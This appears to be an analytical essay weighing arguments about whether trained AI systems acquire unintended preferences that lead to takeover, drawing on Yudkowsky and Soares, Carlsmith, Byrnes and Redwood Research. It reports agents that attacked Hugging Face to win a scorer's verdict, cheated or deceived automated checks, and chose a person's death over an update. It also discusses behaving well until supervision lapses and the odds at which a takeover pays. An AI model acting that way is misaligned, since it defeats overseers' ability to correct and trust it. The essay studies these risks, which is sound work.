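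People's drives were already in place when they learned about genes, and the knowledge did little to change them. In an online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked more than 1,500 people whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to each be born with one of their chromosomes. An ordinary child carries 23 of a parent's chromosomes, so the offer would spread as many gene copies as having about 43,000 children. The supplement gives half that figure because it divides by all 46. About 49% declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll seriously, since the offer came from a "shady superbeing" and Yudkowsky's followers are not typical. But the result fits both Carlsmith's point about timing and their own point about drives.

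Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this point in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, citing conversations in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions. When asked in the abstract, the same models readily explain that encouraging delusions is harmful. They may lose track of that knowledge six hours into a conversation, or something other than friendliness may be driving their answers. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a model that plays a sea captain does not become one, so a model that plays a kind assistant may not be kind.

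Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count only the bad cases. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users and told a journalist that it loved him. Carlsmith argues that if this was evidence that alignment is hard, the rarity of similar episodes since is evidence that it is easier than people feared. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with strange drives would also be helpful in ordinary conversations, so only its behaviour in unusual situations can distinguish it from an aligned one. In one of their examples from 2025, nine out of ten leading models chose, or at least acted out choosing, to let a person die in an invented scenario rather than accept an update.

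They are right about ordinary conversations, which both theories predict equally well. But models have also behaved well in many situations unlike their training, and those successes should count just as the failures do. Carlsmith also observes that misbehaving models usually have aims that people can easily understand, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown. The later attack on Hugging Face fits his description, since satisfying a scorer is also an understandable aim.

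Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize builds training environments for AI systems, object that the theory makes too few testable predictions. They argue that it fits any behaviour, since helpfulness can be attributed to training and harm to strange underlying drives. A forum commenter similarly complained that the comparison with evolution had never helped them predict how any training algorithm works. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they expected odd behaviour in unusual situations and that it appeared. That prediction was correct but imprecise, like predicting that people would enjoy something sweet and fatty.

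The theory would be easier to test if it predicted a trend, for example that more capable models behave worse in unfamiliar situations after the same amount of safety training. The evidence for such a trend is mixed so far. In Anthropic's simulated incident, newer models caused severe harm less often than Mythos 5 did, but severe harm was still common.

### Testing, repairing and late surprises

MacAskill's main objection is that developers are trying to produce AI systems that behave well in new situations, whereas natural selection wasn't trying to produce animals that would maximise their fitness in new environments. He lists several advantages developers have. They can watch a system in a wide range of situations, including ones they design to provoke bad behaviour. They can shape a single mind in detail throughout its training and partly inspect its workings. They can also train against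 a desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded. Christiano makes a similar point in his comparison with breeders.

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had left out most of the argument. On Gillen's reading, the comparison with evolution supports only the claim that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The book adds that some of the complications are hard to notice and hard to fix. A few might appear only after the system has thought and learned for a long time, or after it has reflected on itself and corrected what it sees as mistakes. Others might appear only in new AI systems that it builds. Gillen points out that Yudkowsky and Soares say the situation would be different if every complication appeared early and had an easy solution.

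MacAskill's list bears on these additional steps even if he aimed it at the analogy. Developers can use wide testing and inspection to notice a complication, and detailed training to repair it. Another participant in the exchange thought Gillen's reading was more precise than the book itself, and could not remember the book carefully discussing what happens when developers examine intermediate results and adjust the training. Gillen replied that readers can work this out themselves if strange preferences are hard to see in behaviour and repairs often fail to carry over to new situations.

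Both of those conditions have some support. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting a reward model's bias about length made a chatbot overconfident, and Hacker-Opus would have looked almost normal in tests without a visible grader. But researchers found both problems by deliberately training models and then testing them in the right conditions. Nobody knows how many similar problems they have missed, and the complications that Gillen considers hardest would not appear until later.

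Another reply to MacAskill is that tests can't include some situations. A government that doubts a general's loyalty can give him one battalion at a time, but this doesn't reveal what he would do with the whole army. Staging also couldn't show how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because the person wouldn't believe it was real. The commenter who made this comparison says an AI system that can take over is in a similar position. Testers can't safely give it the real opportunity, and a capable system might recognise a fake one.

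This shows that the decisive situation will be new, but not that behaviour will change in it. In the forum discussion *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commenter remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A difference between two situations matters only if it affects whatever produces the behaviour. The ability to take over would matter a great deal to a system that had behaved well only because it expected punishment, but it might matter much less to one that disliked deceiving people. Testers therefore need to know why a system behaves well, which leads back to the first premise.

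### Learning without supervision

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks observations of current systems cannot settle the dispute, because those systems lack the human ability to keep building up knowledge without outside help. Human brains have hardly changed in 100,000 years. Over that time, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by coming up with ideas, keeping the ones that made sense, and building on them, without an outside designer supplying bigger brains or better lessons. Language models improve from one version to the next mainly because engineers give them more data, larger networks and new training methods.

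Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that no publicly available model combined all three steps to a significant degree. A scientist who notices an error can drop the belief for good, and authors will leave it out of the next textbook. A model could correct itself within a conversation, but its weights stayed the same until somebody trained it again. Byrnes uses Soares's phrase "sharp left turn" for the transition to systems that learn without limit or supervision. Such a system would repeatedly change its own concepts and options, and a preference for obedience that works now might not survive those changes.

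One reader replied that abilities will probably grow gradually, and that if each model is only about 10% more capable than the last, methods that kept one model safe should usually work on the next. Byrnes answered that this argument concerns improvements engineers make between versions, while he worries about what a single system might learn after the engineers have finished. He accepts that the transition could take a couple of years rather than happen overnight, but expects people to waste much of that time.

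Another reader suggested that preferences built from concepts should hold up better in new situations than preferences built from sensory signals. Genes tied human rewards to signals such as sweetness, whereas developers can specify a goal in words, which is a plausible reason to expect less drift in AI than in people. But a concept can also stop fitting when someone's understanding of the world changes. A person who thinks of death as the moment the heart stops has to decide what the word means when surgeons can restart hearts, and two people who shared that concept may decide differently.

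Shao and colleagues studied agents that became less safe as they accumulated memories. These agents already do a little of what Byrnes describes, but they stored simple lessons about what worked, so they are weak evidence about a system that would revise its whole understanding of the world.

### How close to right a preference has to be

The fourth premise relies on the extremal Goodhart effect. Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that if a system optimised the long-term future very hard for values that were not exactly right, that future would be nearly worthless to people. But he denies that developers have to build such a system. They could aim for one that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

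The preferences that matter for this purpose concern actions, not long-term outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie may still refuse when this will lead her to tell five lies later, because she is not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith thinks an AI could treat instructions the same way, by checking whether each action follows them. Such an AI could still pursue long-term projects, but only because somebody had asked it to.

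Carlsmith argues that preferences of this kind can tolerate errors. Suppose one AI values honesty, while another values "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the difference shows up in a situation where it could do serious harm. He compares this with image recognition. A program may recognise cats differently from the way people do, and be fooled by tiny changes to a picture, yet still identify nearly every new photograph correctly. Recognising a cat requires a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible, because searching for an extreme image would turn up images that the concept gets wrong.

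The comparison is weaker if the AI also searches hard for a plan that passes its own check. Imagine an AI that wants to make money and rejects any plan it recognises as dishonest, but fails to recognise one dishonest plan in a thousand. If it considers a single dishonest plan, it rejects that plan 99.9% of the time. If it considers 5,000 and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Although the check only filters plans, the AI's goal of making money puts optimisation pressure on the check's mistakes. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy.

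Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is how much weight to give the rule. If it counts for too little, the AI will break it when the stakes are high enough, and if it counts for too much, the AI may refuse to do anything with the slightest chance of breaking it. He would reduce the first of these two problems partly by limiting what the system can reach. An AI with a hundred dishonest plans available instead of 5,000 would have less than a 10% chance of finding one that passes.

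Yudkowsky has also argued that highly capable agents will tend to act as if they were maximising one consistent measure of value, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing. For example, it might pay for a series of swaps that leaves it back where it started. This would put pressure on agents to abandon rules about actions, which often don't fit a single measure. Carlsmith doubts that the pressure is strong, because people get much further with energy and charm than by removing every inconsistency from their preferences, and a few inconsistencies may do little harm.

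Carlsmith's argument implies that the reasoning that leads people to expect an AI takeover applies even to an AI with perfect long-term values, since it could do more good in control. He wants to avoid that takeover too. He thinks a system that safely accepts instructions may be easier to build than one that deserves unlimited trust, but he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at having to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

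### Two different shifts

Carlsmith places much of his hope in AI systems of intermediate ability, which could do a great deal of research on making stronger systems safe. An AI would then leave its training distribution in two stages. First, it would move from training to supervised research, where people limit its access, check its work and can switch it off. Later, it or a successor might move to a position where nobody could overrule it. The five premises matter to different degrees in the two stages.

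| Premise | From training to supervised research | From supervised research to unchecked power |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves the preference open | Needed | Needed |
| It leaves an unintended mixture | Needed, but one unwanted drive is enough | Needed, and no safe preference outweighs the rest |
| New options change the choices | New tasks and tools, within limits | Options that no test could safely offer |
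| The best options lie far from human interests | Not needed, since careless or biased work can do harm | Needed |
| Correction comes too late | Needed only for a lasting disaster | Needed |

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mainly concerns the move to supervised work. Agents with new tools have cheated, deceived automated checks and attacked other companies, but people noticed, stopped them and began to investigate. Unwanted behaviour under supervision is therefore likely enough to plan for, though people have so far been able to correct it. However, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so supervision was much weaker than it should have been.

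The main danger during supervised research is work that people cannot easily check. An agent that wants high ratings might produce safety research that looks convincing but contains mistakes, and developers could then rely on it when they build the next system. If nobody noticed the mistakes, the move to unchecked power would be more dangerous, even if the agent never wanted power.

Good behaviour under supervision is weaker evidence of how an AI would behave with unchecked power than of how it would behave under further supervision. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from language models may stop applying if AI systems modify themselves or a new algorithm replaces current methods. But MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that present work, including work done with AI help, will fall short. Carlsmith thinks that if systems useful for research follow instructions about as reliably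 as chatbots did in 2025, people could safely get a great deal of help from them, and that if a few copies went wrong, developers could use the others to deal with them.

The supervised stage could reduce the later risk if it lasts long enough and people use it well. But it could end without anyone noticing, because a system that understood its position might behave well until supervision no longer constrained it. Carlsmith says his reply to the book offers no additional comfort about such deception, and that strange motives would make even an honest system's behaviour harder to predict.

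### Preferences that are cheap to satisfy

An AI with an unintended preference might not want much. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), Redwood Research compares such preferences with hunger. Hunger didn't evolve for moral reasons, but a person can be decent when well fed and may steal when starving. If an AI wants a high score from a grader, developers could promise it that score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. They could do this without changing the model that customers use.

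To find out what an AI wants, developers could repeatedly offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of its favourite among the rewards they can easily provide, with a neutral outcome otherwise. If the AI is indifferent, the guaranteed reward is worth about 99% as much to it as its favourite, counting the neutral outcome as zero. Developers would then give it the guaranteed reward after each task in which it appeared to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. Redwood Research tried a simplified version on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having such preferences. When it did choose, it asked for a donation to charity.

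Suppose a failed takeover is worth 0 to an AI, cooperation is worth *C* and a successful takeover is worth *T*. If the AI only compares expected values, it will choose a takeover when the chance of success exceeds *C*/*T*. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | *C* | *T* | Takeover pays above a chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap preferences met, little further ambition | 100 | 101 | 99% |
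| The same, but the AI is only 90% sure the promise will hold | 90 | 101 | 89% |
| Cheap preferences only half met | 50 | 101 | 50% |
| Cheap preferences met, great ambition | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Satisfying the preferences that are easy to satisfy helps most when the AI wants little else. It also removes a bad incentive in training, because developers who refuse an AI what it wants and punish only the misbehaviour they notice may select for an AI that hides its misbehaviour better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer seem to have wanted a favourable verdict. OpenAI could have offered them one for honestly reporting that a task was impossible, though nobody knows whether they would have believed the offer.

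The proposal has drawbacks. An AI that is sure of its reward may stop trying after a few failures, though developers can measure this before release. Satisfying one preference also gives the others more influence, which is welcome if the AI otherwise wants to help. But if 90% of its motivation is an easily satisfied wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, satisfying the first could leave it free to concentrate on the second. It would still have a reason to avoid getting caught seeking power, because it would then lose the reward.

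Developers might also deliberately give an AI a preference that is easy to satisfy. One forum commenter suggested an AI that values the time a tungsten cube spends on a particular desk, with each moment weighted by exp(−0.231*t*), where *t* is the number of years from now. Half of the total value would come from the first three years, so the AI would have little reason to plan for the distant future. But current training cannot install a preference that exactly, which is the problem the argument started from.

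Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would stay satisfied. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they point out that a person can get enough oxygen but still want a better world, so the person's preferences as a whole have no limit. An AI with many preferences probably has at least one without a limit. Even a limited preference could lead it to seek more resources, to be slightly more certain of getting what it wants. They add in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that a lazy agent will still make large changes when they become easy, just as someone with no great ambitions might well ask a reliable genie to wipe out malaria.

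Carlsmith answers that wanting more does not make a takeover worth attempting. The AI in the first row of the table would always prefer control, but it would not risk a comfortable position for one extra point unless it was more than 99% sure of success. A dislike of deceiving or harming people would raise that figure. His argument is therefore strongest while AI systems are still weak enough to fail, since an AI with a 99.9% chance of success would take over for that one extra point. Redwood Research agrees that its proposal cannot keep vastly more powerful systems under control.
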